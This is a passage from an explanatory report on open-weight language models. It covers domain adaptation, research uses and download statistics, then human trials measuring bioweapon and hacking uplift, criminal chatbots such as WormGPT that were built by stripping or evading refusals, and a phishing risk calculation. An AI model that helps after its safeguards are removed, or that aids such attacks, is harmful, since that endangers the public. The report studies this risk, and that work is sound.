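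| Zephyr 7B | Mistral 7B | General conversation | 48.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B | Practice questions | 53.2 |
| Meditron-7B | Llama 2 7B | Medical text, then practice questions | 57.5 |
| Clinical Camel 70B | Llama 2 70B | Medical dialogues and articles, with QLoRA | 57.4 |
| Med42 70B | Llama 2 70B | Medical instructions | 63.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | Llama 2 70B | Practice questions | 67.2 |
| Meditron-70B | Llama 2 70B | Medical text, then practice questions | 69.0 |

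The two weeks of medical training added only 1.8 points. When the researchers had each model reason step by step five times and took the most common answer, the gap grew to 2.8 points, with scores of 72.0 with the medical training and 69.2 without it. Fine-tuning on the practice questions added more, about 6 points over the 60.8 that Llama 2 70B averaged before any fine-tuning with a few examples in the prompt, at a small fraction of the cost. Some of that gain probably came from learning the format of the tests.

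Hernández Cano and colleagues compared Meditron-70B with closed models and report that it beat GPT-3.5 and came within 5% of GPT-4 and 10% of Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical model. Llama 2 70B, the model they adapted, already achieved most of this performance.

Hugging Face made Zephyr 7B by distilling the conversational behavior of larger models into Mistral 7B, with no special medical training. It scored 11 points higher than Mistral's own chat version, Mistral 7B Instruct. Much of that difference comes from one test, on which Mistral 7B Instruct scored 17.8%. Guessing among the test's three possible answers would score about 33%, so the model was probably failing to answer in the required form. Without that test, Zephyr's lead is 7 points. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions can make it more useful in fields the training never covered.

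Later tests cast doubt on whether training general models on medical papers improves them. Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, compared seven public medical models with the general models they came from. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical model was better in 12.1% of comparisons, tied in 49.8% and worse in 38.2%.

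Jeong and colleagues got less favorable results than earlier studies largely because of their method. They looked for the best prompt for each model separately. Using a prompt that suits the new model can put the old one at a disadvantage, so that a gain better wording would have produced without training looks like an effect of the training. They also counted a small lead as a tie if chance could explain it.

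*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) also found little improvement in the medical models on questions based on real clinical notes, which might test learning that exam questions miss. Some of these questions ask what an abbreviation means in context, since "MS", for example, can stand for multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve).

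These results apply to models prompted with at most a few examples. They don't rule out gains like Meditron-70B's, which appeared after fine-tuning on practice questions. But training on billions of tokens of medical papers looks like poor value for a clinic with a limited budget, which should try careful prompting first and then LoRA on examples of its task.

None of these scores shows that a model is safe to use on patients. Hernández Cano and colleagues advise against using Meditron in medicine without much more testing, including randomized trials in real practice.

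### A model for Taiwan

Adaptation did much more for a language that Llama 2 handled badly. People in Taiwan write Chinese in traditional characters, while most Chinese training text uses the simplified characters of mainland China. In *Taiwan LLM*, Lin and Chen (2023) trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 35 billion tokens of Taiwanese social media, news, reference works and books. They then fine-tuned it on instructions, conversations and 20,000 pieces of user feedback.

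They used up to 48 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At the speed Meta trained Llama 2 13B, one pass through the Taiwanese text would take about 6,500 hours on a single older A100 chip and cost about $13,000 at $2 an hour.

| Model | Average of seven tests | Taiwanese culture | School and professional exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, chat version | 34.1% | 59.2% | 35.4% |
| Taiwan LLM 13B | 54.0% | 70.9% | 39.0% |
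| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 54.0% | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| GPT-4 | 58.0% | 53.4% | 60.5% |

The average rose by 20 points, to the level of GPT-3.5. Taiwan LLM beat both OpenAI models on local culture but remained far behind them on exams.

Some of Lin and Chen's examples show how local knowledge helps a model interpret a question. Asked what "22K" means, ChatGPT explained the purity of gold. Taiwan LLM explained that the term refers to a starting salary of about 22,000 Taiwan dollars and to complaints about low graduate pay. When a shop assistant in Taiwan asks whether a customer has a "carrier", the question is about electronic receipts, but ChatGPT thought it was about a shopping bag.

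Instruction tuning accounts for more of the improvement than the Taiwanese text does. The model still averaged 46.8% without the 35 billion tokens of Taiwanese text. Adding 9 billion tokens of filtered web pages lowered the average from 54.0% to 46.1%, presumably because the quality was poor.

Lin and Chen also depended on a closed model, GPT-3.5, to translate many of their training prompts and write the answers. Zephyr's developers likewise relied on larger models. Without a stronger model to learn from, an outsider adapting the open weights would have had to write or collect many more examples.

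Taiwan LLM's advantage over other open models may have been brief. A few months later, its creators helped build a broader test covering 37 subjects. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran 24 models on it in *Measuring Taiwanese Mandarin Language Understanding* and found that open-weight models tailored to Taiwan trailed those built for simplified Chinese, which trailed closed multilingual models. A better general model can overtake an adapted one within months, and its developers then have to decide whether to adapt a newer model, though they can reuse their data.

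The most striking gain from adaptation in 2025 came when DeepSeek, which trains its own models, distilled R1's reasoning into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B. Anyone could download the result, and most people who benefit from an adapted model had no part in adapting it.

### Research that needs the weights

For some users, having the weights matters more than any improvement in test scores. Michaelov and colleagues sort research on language models by what a scientist wants to conclude. A closed model is enough to show that some model can do a task, because a single success proves it. It is also enough to produce candidate solutions that people can check, such as mathematical proofs.

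Researchers can't use a closed model for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the calculations inside a model produce its behavior, because a chat window gives no access to those calculations. With an open-weight model, a researcher might record the numbers inside a layer while the model reads thousands of sentences, then test whether they can tell from those numbers if each sentence's subject is singular or plural. They might then change the numbers and see whether the model picks the wrong verb form.

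Other studies are possible with a closed model, but their results are hard to interpret because the product may include a hidden prompt, a filter, a search engine or a calculator. If the product gets better at arithmetic, outsiders can't tell whether the language model improved or the company added a calculator.

The weights also give access to the model's probabilities. For example, a researcher can read the probability the model assigns to each possible diagnosis and check whether diagnoses with a probability of 90% are right about 90% of the time. A chatbot can write "I am 90% sure", but Michaelov and colleagues point out that this text need not match the probabilities the model calculated.

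Safety filters can also hinder research. Kapoor and Bommasani cite research that simulated how people behave on social media, including how they abuse one another. Most closed models would refuse to write the abusive posts.

Researchers also use open-weight models so that others can repeat their experiments. OpenAI has withdrawn the 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 that appear in published studies, so nobody can repeat those experiments, while anyone can still run Mistral 7B on the same questions. However, to find out whether a model's bias came from its training text, a researcher needs the training text as well as the weights, and neither Meta nor Mistral AI released it.

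Research on adapting models also depends on open weights. Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned more than 1,000 models to find out which methods and data worked best. They could do this because they had the weights of several model families in many sizes. The resulting software now lets other people fine-tune models on their own GPUs.

### Data that has to stay in the building

A hospital may have thousands of old discharge letters that would make good training examples, but it can't send them to an outside company without a suitable contract, and in some places it can't send them at all. If it downloads a model's weights, it can fine-tune the model on its own server.

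The hospital would need one 48 GB graphics card to adapt a 70-billion-parameter model with QLoRA. The resulting correction file could be about 45 MB, small enough to email. It needs the same protection as the letters, and emailing it to another hospital would be unwise, because a model can memorize parts of its training data and the file might reveal details about patients.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Concordia AI and Z.AI, 2026) adds places without a reliable internet connection, languages that commercial developers neglect, security teams that want to study an attack on their own machines, and governments that want data to stay under local control. Concordia AI is an AI safety organization, but Z.AI makes the open-weight GLM models and benefits when people think well of such releases.

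These are good reasons to expect private use, but we can't tell from them how much of it there is. An agency that downloads a model once and runs it behind a firewall for three years leaves almost no public trace.

### Downloads, derivatives and users

The best public evidence of reach is the number of downloads from Hugging Face. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, track about 1,500 leading open language models there. Their figures for 23 May 2026 include these:

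| Model | Parameters | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, chat version | 70 billion | 4.9 million |
| Llama 2 13B, chat version | 13 billion | 15.5 million |
| Llama 2 7B, base version | 7 billion | 31.2 million |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 7 billion | 58.7 million |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8 billion | 152.4 million |
| DeepSeek R1 (Qwen 32B) | 33 billion | 24.7 million |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 11.7 million |

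One version of Mistral 7B has 12 times as many downloads as the chat version of Llama 2 70B. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand count. By this measure, most downloads were of models below the 2023 US size threshold.

But download counts only measure how often a file is requested. Programmers often set up software that downloads a model automatically whenever they test a change. If it runs 50 times a day, it adds 18,250 downloads a year without anyone using the model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an old Meta model with 125 million parameters that a popular program downloads as part of its own tests. Small models are quick to download, so automated tests inflate their counts most.

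Hugging Face's download count can also understate a model's use. A hosting company can download a model once and serve a million people with it, and the count excludes copies from other sources, including Mistral AI's original torrent.

Longpre and colleagues reduce the problem by counting each user at most once a day for each model. Their data runs from June 2020 to August 2025 and covers 851,000 models, including ones for images and speech. The average size of a downloaded model grew from 827 million parameters in 2023 to about 20 billion in 2025, but the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. A minority of users moved to very large models, while the typical download stayed far smaller than Mistral 7B. Many of those small models sort or search text and images and can't hold a conversation.

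Derivatives are better evidence that somebody did something with a model. Lambert and Brand count fine-tuned versions and LoRA files on Hugging Face with more than five downloads, excluding copies only converted for home use. In December 2023, 57% of new derivatives were based on Mistral AI's models, mainly Mistral 7B and Mixtral. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024. Alibaba's Qwen share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Developers evidently switch quickly when a better starting point appears. These figures omit derivatives that companies keep private.

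Paid use is harder to measure. The marketplace OpenRouter publishes how many tokens each of its models processes. According to Lambert and Brand, Meta's share of open-model use there fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero that August. They had data for only the ten most-used models each month, so "zero" means that no Meta model was in the top ten. By January 2026, DeepSeek had 31.1% and Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, had 27.2% with a model released the month before. Longpre and colleagues consider OpenRouter a poor guide to overall use because its customers and selection of models are unusual.

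They also cite an estimate that closed models have 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. If both figures describe the same market, open models cost customers about a fifth as much for the same amount of use. This saving is a benefit of open weights to businesses that never handle the weights themselves.

### Does the public benefit directly?

Far more people use hosted chatbots than download models. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). Lambert and Brand report that models from Alibaba and eight other leading open-model developers had about 225 million downloads in February 2026, or roughly 56 million a week. Even if every download came from a different person, that would be less than 5% of OpenAI's weekly users.

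The comparison is rough. Someone who downloaded a model last year may still use it every day, which would make the download count too low as a measure of use, while the automatic downloads make it too high. But these errors would have to be very large for direct use of open weights to be nearly as common as use of ChatGPT.

Some members of the public run models themselves. Longpre and colleagues found that 16.4% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025 went to files from a group that converts models for LM Studio, a desktop app that requires no coding. That group and two similar ones together accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. These volunteers and small companies convert models as TheBloke did in 2023, and without them many people who own a suitable computer could not run a new model on it.

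Most people, however, probably benefit through the products developers build. A patient whose hospital uses a local model to draft letters gains from the release, and so does a shopper who asks a store's chatbot about a refund, though neither chose the model or could name it. How much they gain depends on the developer, who could often have used a closed model instead.

### What still keeps people out

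Open weights give everyone access to a model's files, but Kapoor and Bommasani note that a lack of expertise or computing power can still stop people from using them.

LoRA has removed much of the hardware barrier to fine-tuning small models, but it hardly helps with the largest. Kimi K3's weights alone would fill twenty 80 GB cards before any fine-tuning began. Concordia AI and Z.AI argue that the cost and skill needed to run and fine-tune the biggest models limit the risk of misuse mainly to well-resourced groups. The same requirements also limit legitimate users with few resources, such as a rural clinic or a small charity.

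For models that fit on one graphics card, skill may be a greater obstacle than hardware. Software can automate the LoRA steps, but someone still has to choose the training examples, remove the bad ones and test whether the new model is better. If Jeong and colleagues are right about the medical models, university researchers have got the testing wrong. A small business that fine-tunes a model and tries it on ten questions could easily pay for a change that made the model worse.

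Language is a barrier at every stage. Llama 2 has no tokens for many Chinese characters, so it breaks each of them into bytes, usually three, and uses one token per byte. A character in a Taiwanese reader's text can therefore take three tokens instead of one. If all the characters in a text were split this way, the model's 4,096-token limit would allow only about 1,365 of them. The extra tokens also make responses take longer.

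Adaptation can make up for some of this, but it needs text. Lin and Chen had 35 billion tokens from a rich society with a large press. A language with a few million speakers and little online writing may have nothing comparable, and the trouble with Taiwan LLM's web pages suggests that scraping whatever exists can do harm. Even projects meant for poorer countries tend to use English. Meditron's guidelines include advice for clinics with few resources and for humanitarian emergencies, but the researchers removed every document that wasn't in English because Llama 2 was trained mostly on English text.

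## What have experiments found about help with serious harm?

People with bad intentions can also adapt these models cheaply. Anyone who has a model's weights can undo its training to refuse dangerous requests, so once the weights are public, the most important question is how much the model can actually help. Researchers have studied biological weapons most, because a single successful attack could kill a great many people. They have also tested how much models help with hacking.

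*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three ways to test for help with serious harm: expert red-teaming, human trials, and automated tests that put questions or tasks to the model alone. Only human trials measure uplift directly.

### The experiment on Llama 2 70B

The best-known experiment on a 2023 open-weight model was a hackathon at MIT with 17 participants. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) described it in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, three months after Meta released Llama 2. The participants ranged from beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology, though none of the students specialized in viruses. The organizers asked them to play a terrorist who wants to obtain a historical pandemic virus, and chose a virus to which most people now have some immunity so that the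 exercise would create little danger.

Each participant spent one to three hours questioning two versions of Llama 2 70B side by side, and could search the web for papers mentioned in the answers. One was Meta's standard chat model. Outside developers had altered the other to answer any request, and the researchers had trained it further on published virology papers.

The organizers told participants to make their bad intentions obvious because Gopal and colleagues were interested in future models with much better safeguards than Llama 2's. Meta's chat model reliably refused blatant requests, so for those requests it could stand in for a future model that refuses everything dangerous. The altered version then showed what people could get from such a model once its refusals were removed.

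Eleven of the 17 participants followed this instruction closely. The chat model nearly always refused them, while the altered model nearly always tried to answer, often after a remark about ethics or the law. All but one participant found the altered model much more helpful. The extra training on virology papers made no noticeable difference, which is consistent with the weak results of training general models on medical papers.

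No participant obtained a complete plan, although the researchers judged that one came very close. False answers, including references to papers that don't exist, wasted a lot of time. The researchers later questioned the altered model and found that it could supply every missing piece if asked the right question. They estimated that a user who could recognize and ignore false answers would need about 30 minutes. But a person who can do that already knows a good deal of biology, so we can't infer much about beginners from this estimate.

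The standard chat model could give the same information if a user worked hard enough to get around its refusals. The two versions therefore differed mainly in which requests they refused, and much less in the information they could provide.

### What the experiment left open

The most serious weakness of Gopal and colleagues' study is that no group worked with web search alone. The study therefore measured how people did with a model, but not the model's uplift over web search. A participant who learned something from the altered model might have learned it just as quickly from a search engine.

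The sample was also small, and the researchers recruited participants through their professional networks. If each participant had a 16% chance of producing a complete plan, all 17 would still fail about one time in twenty, so the lack of any success doesn't show that success was very unlikely. The same team designed the experiment, wrote the checklist of necessary information and judged the chat logs against it. Nobody did any laboratory work, so even a complete plan wouldn't have shown that the participant could carry it out.

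*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a critical review of the early research, found that an earlier study by some of the same researchers also lacked an internet-only group. In that study, three small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack. In every study that did have an internet-only group, any increase in risk was too small to distinguish from chance. The review adds that biological knowledge is only one of the things an attacker needs.

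Gopal and colleagues accept that participants could have found the information elsewhere, but argue that a model makes it quicker to find and easier to understand, which affects what people attempt. This is plausible, but the study had no internet-only group to test it. If convenience matters, people with the model should get further in three hours than people with only the internet.

They also reply that they were simulating future models. They expected later models to give fewer of the false answers that held participants back with Llama 2. They were right, as later models are far more capable. But the experiment could not show whether a more capable model gives a beginner much more practical help.

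Gopal and colleagues tested only the 70-billion-parameter model, so we don't know whether Mistral 7B would have helped less. This means we also can't use their experiment to judge whether the 2023 US size threshold made sense.

### The first trials with a comparison group

Two trials published in early 2024 included the missing comparison. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) describe one, run by the research institute RAND, in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. According to Walsh (2024), RAND recruited 15 groups of three people to plan a biological attack. It randomly assigned the groups to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The groups with a model did not score significantly higher, and RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk".

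OpenAI ran the other trial on its own closed model, GPT-4. VentureBeat's *OpenAI study reveals surprising role of AI in future biological threat creation* reports that half of the 100 participants were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and the other half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned the members of each half to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. The participants then answered questions about each stage of creating a biological threat. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) calls this "at most a mild uplift" and says it is not large enough to be conclusive.

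Walsh warned against treating either result as definitive and thought they were more useful as a guide to designing better studies. That seems right, because with only 15 groups, RAND could have detected a very large effect but would probably have missed a modest one. Both trials also assessed only written answers.

Later that year, Meta tested Llama 3 405B, an open-weight model and the largest in its series. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a study in which 62 Meta employees, some experts in hacking and some novices, attempted simulated cyberattacks. They did one challenge with the internet alone and a second with both the internet and the model. Neither novices nor experts did significantly better with the model. Practice on the first challenge should have helped them on the second, which makes the lack of a clear gain more convincing. In a separate test, small teams planned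 fictitious chemical or biological attacks, and Meta again found no significant uplift over using the internet alone.

Meta also gave Llama 3 70B and 405B control of a computer to test whether they could carry out a simulated ransomware attack without human help. The models could survey the network but failed to break in. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) still advises companies that host Llama 3 to screen requests with a separate filter.

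Meta had an interest in finding that its model was safe to release, and it used its own staff as participants. But its results agree with RAND's, and together the 2024 trials give little reason to think that models of that generation made attacks much easier.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Written plans are a poor test of laboratory work, where people spill things, contaminate samples and misread instructions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial in a real laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience came in for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks.

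The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, without chatbots or AI summaries in their search results. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using language models, but no technical help. They worked on five tasks, such as growing cells and assembling DNA, that used harmless materials to simulate the work of making a virus. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

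Four people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people with the internet alone (6.6%). We can learn almost nothing from a difference of one person. The statistical range is so wide that the models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by 2.6.

The tasks were much harder than the trial's designers expected. The designers had assumed about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would complete the core tasks. Biologists and experienced forecasters who made predictions for a companion study expected 12% and 27%. So few participants succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect, even if the models had doubled the odds of success.

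Other measures were more favorable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the model group finished about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the model group than of the internet group reached the step. When they combined all five tasks, they estimated that a model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, concludes that the models probably had no large effect but may have helped modestly.

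Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the model group rated it above any single language model. Between the second and the eighth week, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

A common explanation for the small effect is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn by practice and can't easily pick up from text. If so, better models might never help beginners much. YouTube's popularity fits this explanation, since a video can show what a healthy dish of cells looks like.

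Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another cause. With colleagues at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, they read the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They focused on one part of the DNA task, choosing the right materials from a list, which people could do entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having chosen correctly, but only 12 of them succeeded in the laboratory, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle.

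But many of the 56 had asked for several materials, only some of which were correct. According to their notebooks, only 29 used the right materials and method in their last attempt. Of these, 12 succeeded at the hands-on part, or 41%, compared with 21% of all 56. The other 27 could not have succeeded however skilled they were, often because the models had given them bad advice. The 41% is probably too high an estimate for the whole group, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers.

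Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. A repeat of the trial with newer models could therefore find a larger effect. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot study with beginners, recommends this sort of analysis, which focuses more on how models help than on statistical significance.

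*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further, arguing that the simplest routes to biological misuse require only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak protection. The trial partly supports this. More than half of the participants without AI learned to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard without a teacher. But about 94% of all participants failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks, even with a fully equipped laboratory and all materials supplied.

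### Larger gains at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found much larger gains on biology tasks done entirely at a computer. Novices had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, alternating between the internet alone and the internet with several language models. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, usually did one longer task each, either with or without models.

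Overall, the models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, making them between three and four times as accurate. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. At 5% accuracy the odds are 5 to 95, or 0.053, and multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of 18%.

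The results varied a lot from one test to another:

| Test | Novices with the internet | Novices with models too | Experts with the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on work with human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Virology troubleshooting questions | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| A DNA design task that needs programming | 16.7% | 77.8% | No figure |
| A long virology design problem | 58.2% | 53.4% | No figure |

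On two of these tests, novices with models scored higher than experts without them. On the long design problem, the models' advantage disappeared. Zhang and colleagues think this is because they gave every participant the scientific paper that the solution depended on, which left people without a model much less searching to do. This suggests that much of the uplift elsewhere came from finding the right information. If so, a person who already knows which paper to read has less to gain from a model.

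The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a test of general molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices with models scored 25.3% and experts scored 32.5%. Many participants evidently didn't trust correct answers or didn't know how to ask for them.

The study has its own weaknesses. All the written answers came from only ten people, and participants knew whether they were supposed to be getting help. Some people in the internet-only condition may have secretly used a chatbot, although that would make the uplift look smaller than it was.

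### Why the results are compatible

The laboratory trial and the computer-based study measured different things, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing such estimates directly. It recommends measuring separately how well people find information, plan an experiment, solve problems, do the physical work and recover from failure. A model can be very helpful for finding information but nearly useless for the physical work.

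Suppose that a project requires a correct design and then successful laboratory work. A model raises a novice's chance of getting the design right from 5% to 17%, as in the computer-based study, but doesn't help with the laboratory work, which succeeds 10% of the time (an invented figure). The chance of completing the whole project then more than triples, from 0.5% to 1.7%. But in a trial with 77 people per group, we would expect about 0.4 successes without the model and 1.3 with it, a difference that a trial of that size would rarely detect.

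A finding of "no significant difference" is only partly reassuring. The laboratory trial makes a large effect unlikely for novices with mid-2025 models, but it can't exclude a small one. Even an extra 1.2 successes per 100 people, as in the example, would be alarming if the task could start a pandemic.

How much a model helps also depends on the attacker. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a person working alone gains information and advice but still has to do the physical work, while an organized group can pass the information to members with the right skills and equipment. A government already has experts and gains less in relative terms, but even a modest improvement could matter because it has so much to build on. Most of the trials tested novices, so they provide little evidence about these better-equipped groups.

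Better laboratory performance would not bring a proportional increase in attacks either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports forecasters' estimate that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found that models made laboratory success five times as likely. These are judgments about events with very little data, though the forecasters' risk estimates converged somewhat after they saw the 2025 trial's results and one another's forecasts.

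### What this implies for open-weight models

Both 2026 studies used mainly closed models, so applying their results to open-weight models requires inference. The results may carry over because open-weight models have since caught up with the closed models of mid-2025. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tested 13 open-weight models on 100 questions about laboratory work with human pathogens. The models scored between 48.3% and 61%, compared with 31% for experts. The closed models in the computer-based study averaged 41.1% without human help on a version of the same test. This comparison is approximate because the questions may have differed.

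One of the 13 was Meta's Muse Glimmer, which fits on a single gaming graphics card, so a person with a good home computer can run a model that answers these questions better than experts did. In 2023, nobody outside the big laboratories could run anything comparable.

Refusals offer limited protection even before anyone alters a model. When Reflection AI gave the same 13 models 398 high-risk biology requests, Muse Glimmer refused 77.1%, Reflection's own Beam 64.6% and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 61.3%. The other ten each refused 35.9% or fewer. However, 89.6% of the participants who used models in the computer-based study gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards, and they mainly used closed models. If closed models were already that easy to use for such tasks, releasing an equally capable open-weight model added less than its weak refusals might suggest.

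In 2026, before releasing its open-weight model Beam, Reflection AI also ran a human trial comparing it with Moonshot's larger open-weight model, Kimi K3. Beam has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion per token. Twenty people without scientific training each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the historical virus that the MIT participants had asked about. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, with no other source of information, and an expert graded the plans.

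Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. The Beam group averaged 0.4 and the Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6. Nearly all of the difference came from one person with Kimi K3 who scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection concluded that neither model offers "material bio uplift to novice threat actors".

That conclusion goes too far. Without an internet-only group, Reflection could not measure uplift over existing tools. The median score of zero in both groups is reassuring about a typical novice, but a terrorist attack needs only one capable person, and one of the 20 participants got much further than the rest. That person may have been lucky, unusually good at questioning a model or better informed than the recruiters realized, and the trial was too small to show which. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, though Reflection says it is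 beginning laboratory trials for more capable models.

The evidence supports some rough conclusions. On biology tasks done at a computer, a good open-weight model from 2026 probably helps a novice at least as much as the closed models of 2025 did. In the laboratory, those closed models gave no large benefit even with their safety filters off, so refusals can't explain the weak result. A current open-weight model might do better because it makes fewer mistakes, but none of these trials has tested that.

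Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B are much weaker than any of the models in the 2026 trials, so they are unlikely to have given a beginner much practical help with a biological weapon beyond what the internet already offered. As Gopal and colleagues said, the danger they warned about came from later models.

### Recorded misuse

The documented criminal use of open-weight models has been much more ordinary. In July 2023 the security company SlashNext described WormGPT, a chatbot advertised on criminal forums. SlashNext had it write an email for a common fraud, in which a scammer poses as an executive and presses an employee to pay a false invoice, and found the email persuasive. According to the company, WormGPT was based on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters, which is smaller than Mistral 7B and far below the US size threshold.

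In June 2025 another security company, Cato Networks, examined two newer chatbots that criminals were selling under the same name. One used Mistral AI's open-weight Mixtral. The other sent users' requests to xAI's hosted model, Grok, with instructions meant to get around its refusals. Some of this business would evidently have existed without open weights, since criminals were managing to use a closed model too.

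Neither company measured uplift. A fluent email may help a scammer who writes English badly, but people wrote convincing scam emails long before language models, and we don't know how many more victims paid because of these tools. The total harm could be large even if each scammer gains very little, since one person can send thousands of messages.

Public records also give a lopsided picture of how often people misuse each kind of model. Companies that host models can publish the abuse they detect, but the developer of a downloaded model can't see how people use it. An investigator who finds a scam email usually can't tell which model wrote it, if any did. The public learned that Chinese military researchers had adapted a Llama model only because the researchers published a paper about it.

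## How should the added risk of one more release be judged?

Misuse of an open-weight model doesn't by itself show that its release added to the danger, since some criminals were using a hosted model for the same purpose. Researchers and officials have proposed several ways to judge what a release adds.

### Six steps

Kapoor and Bommasani proposed a way to do this in 2024, which they adapted from the methods computer security specialists use to analyze threats. It has six steps:

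1. Identify the threat. Name the harm, how someone would cause it and who that person is, since a lone hacker has different means from a government.
2. Describe the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm happens without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defenses, such as spam filters and criminal law.
4. Look for evidence of added risk, compared with closed models, search engines and other tools.
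5. Judge how easily people could defend against the added risk. They may improve their defenses, sometimes with the help of the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and Bommasani then checked seven studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found that six left steps incomplete. Those six couldn't show on their own that open weights had increased the danger, though they weren't necessarily wrong. The phishing study, for example, clearly described the threat as a low-skilled scammer who plans a campaign and has a model write the emails. But it didn't examine whether those emails would get past the filters in email services and operating systems.

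The added risk depends heavily on the type of harm. Kapoor and Bommasani judged it to be low for finding security flaws in software. They showed ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B the same faulty code, and both spotted the flaw. Defenders can also run such tools on their own software and fix what they find. The added risk was considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Open-weight image models let people without special skills make pictures of a specific person, and some run on a phone or a laptop. A closed service could block such requests.

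### Phishing with Llama 2 70B

Phishing means sending messages that trick people into handing over money or passwords. For the first step, the example is a scammer who writes English badly and owns a good home computer. The existing risk was high in July 2023, because phishing is much older than language models and ChatGPT had been available for eight months. The main existing defense is the email filter, which can catch a message whether a person or a model wrote it.

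Some invented numbers show how the remaining steps work. Suppose the scammer sends 10,000 emails, filters stop 95% of them, and 1% of the people who receive a clumsy email fall for it, which makes 5 victims. If fluent writing doubles the success rate to 2%, there are 10. Llama 2 70B adds those 5 extra victims only if the scammer can't get a hosted chatbot to write the emails, since otherwise he would already get 10. That may be rare, because a fake invoice reads much like a real one, so a chatbot is unlikely to refuse to write one.

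Better defenses could outweigh even that gain. If email companies blocked 98% of scam emails instead of 95%, the scammer with fluent emails would get only 4 victims, fewer than he used to get with clumsy ones.

Llama 2 70B probably added little to phishing. This conclusion is based on comparison rather than measurement, and on the assumption that the model only improves the wording. A model might also make it easy to tailor each message to its recipient. If tailored messages got past filters more often, the added risk would be larger, though hosted chatbots can tailor messages too.

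### The same test for Mistral 7B

Mistral 7B was too small for the US definition, but it could be more useful to this scammer than Llama 2 70B. The larger model knows more facts, but a fake invoice doesn't require many, and the smaller model writes faster. Suppose an email takes 200 tokens, or about 150 words. At 10 tokens per second, Mistral 7B can write one in 20 seconds on a laptop, while Llama 2 70B needs nearly three minutes on a desktop without a large graphics card. That comes to about 4,300 emails a day for Mistral 7B and 500 for Llama 2 70B.

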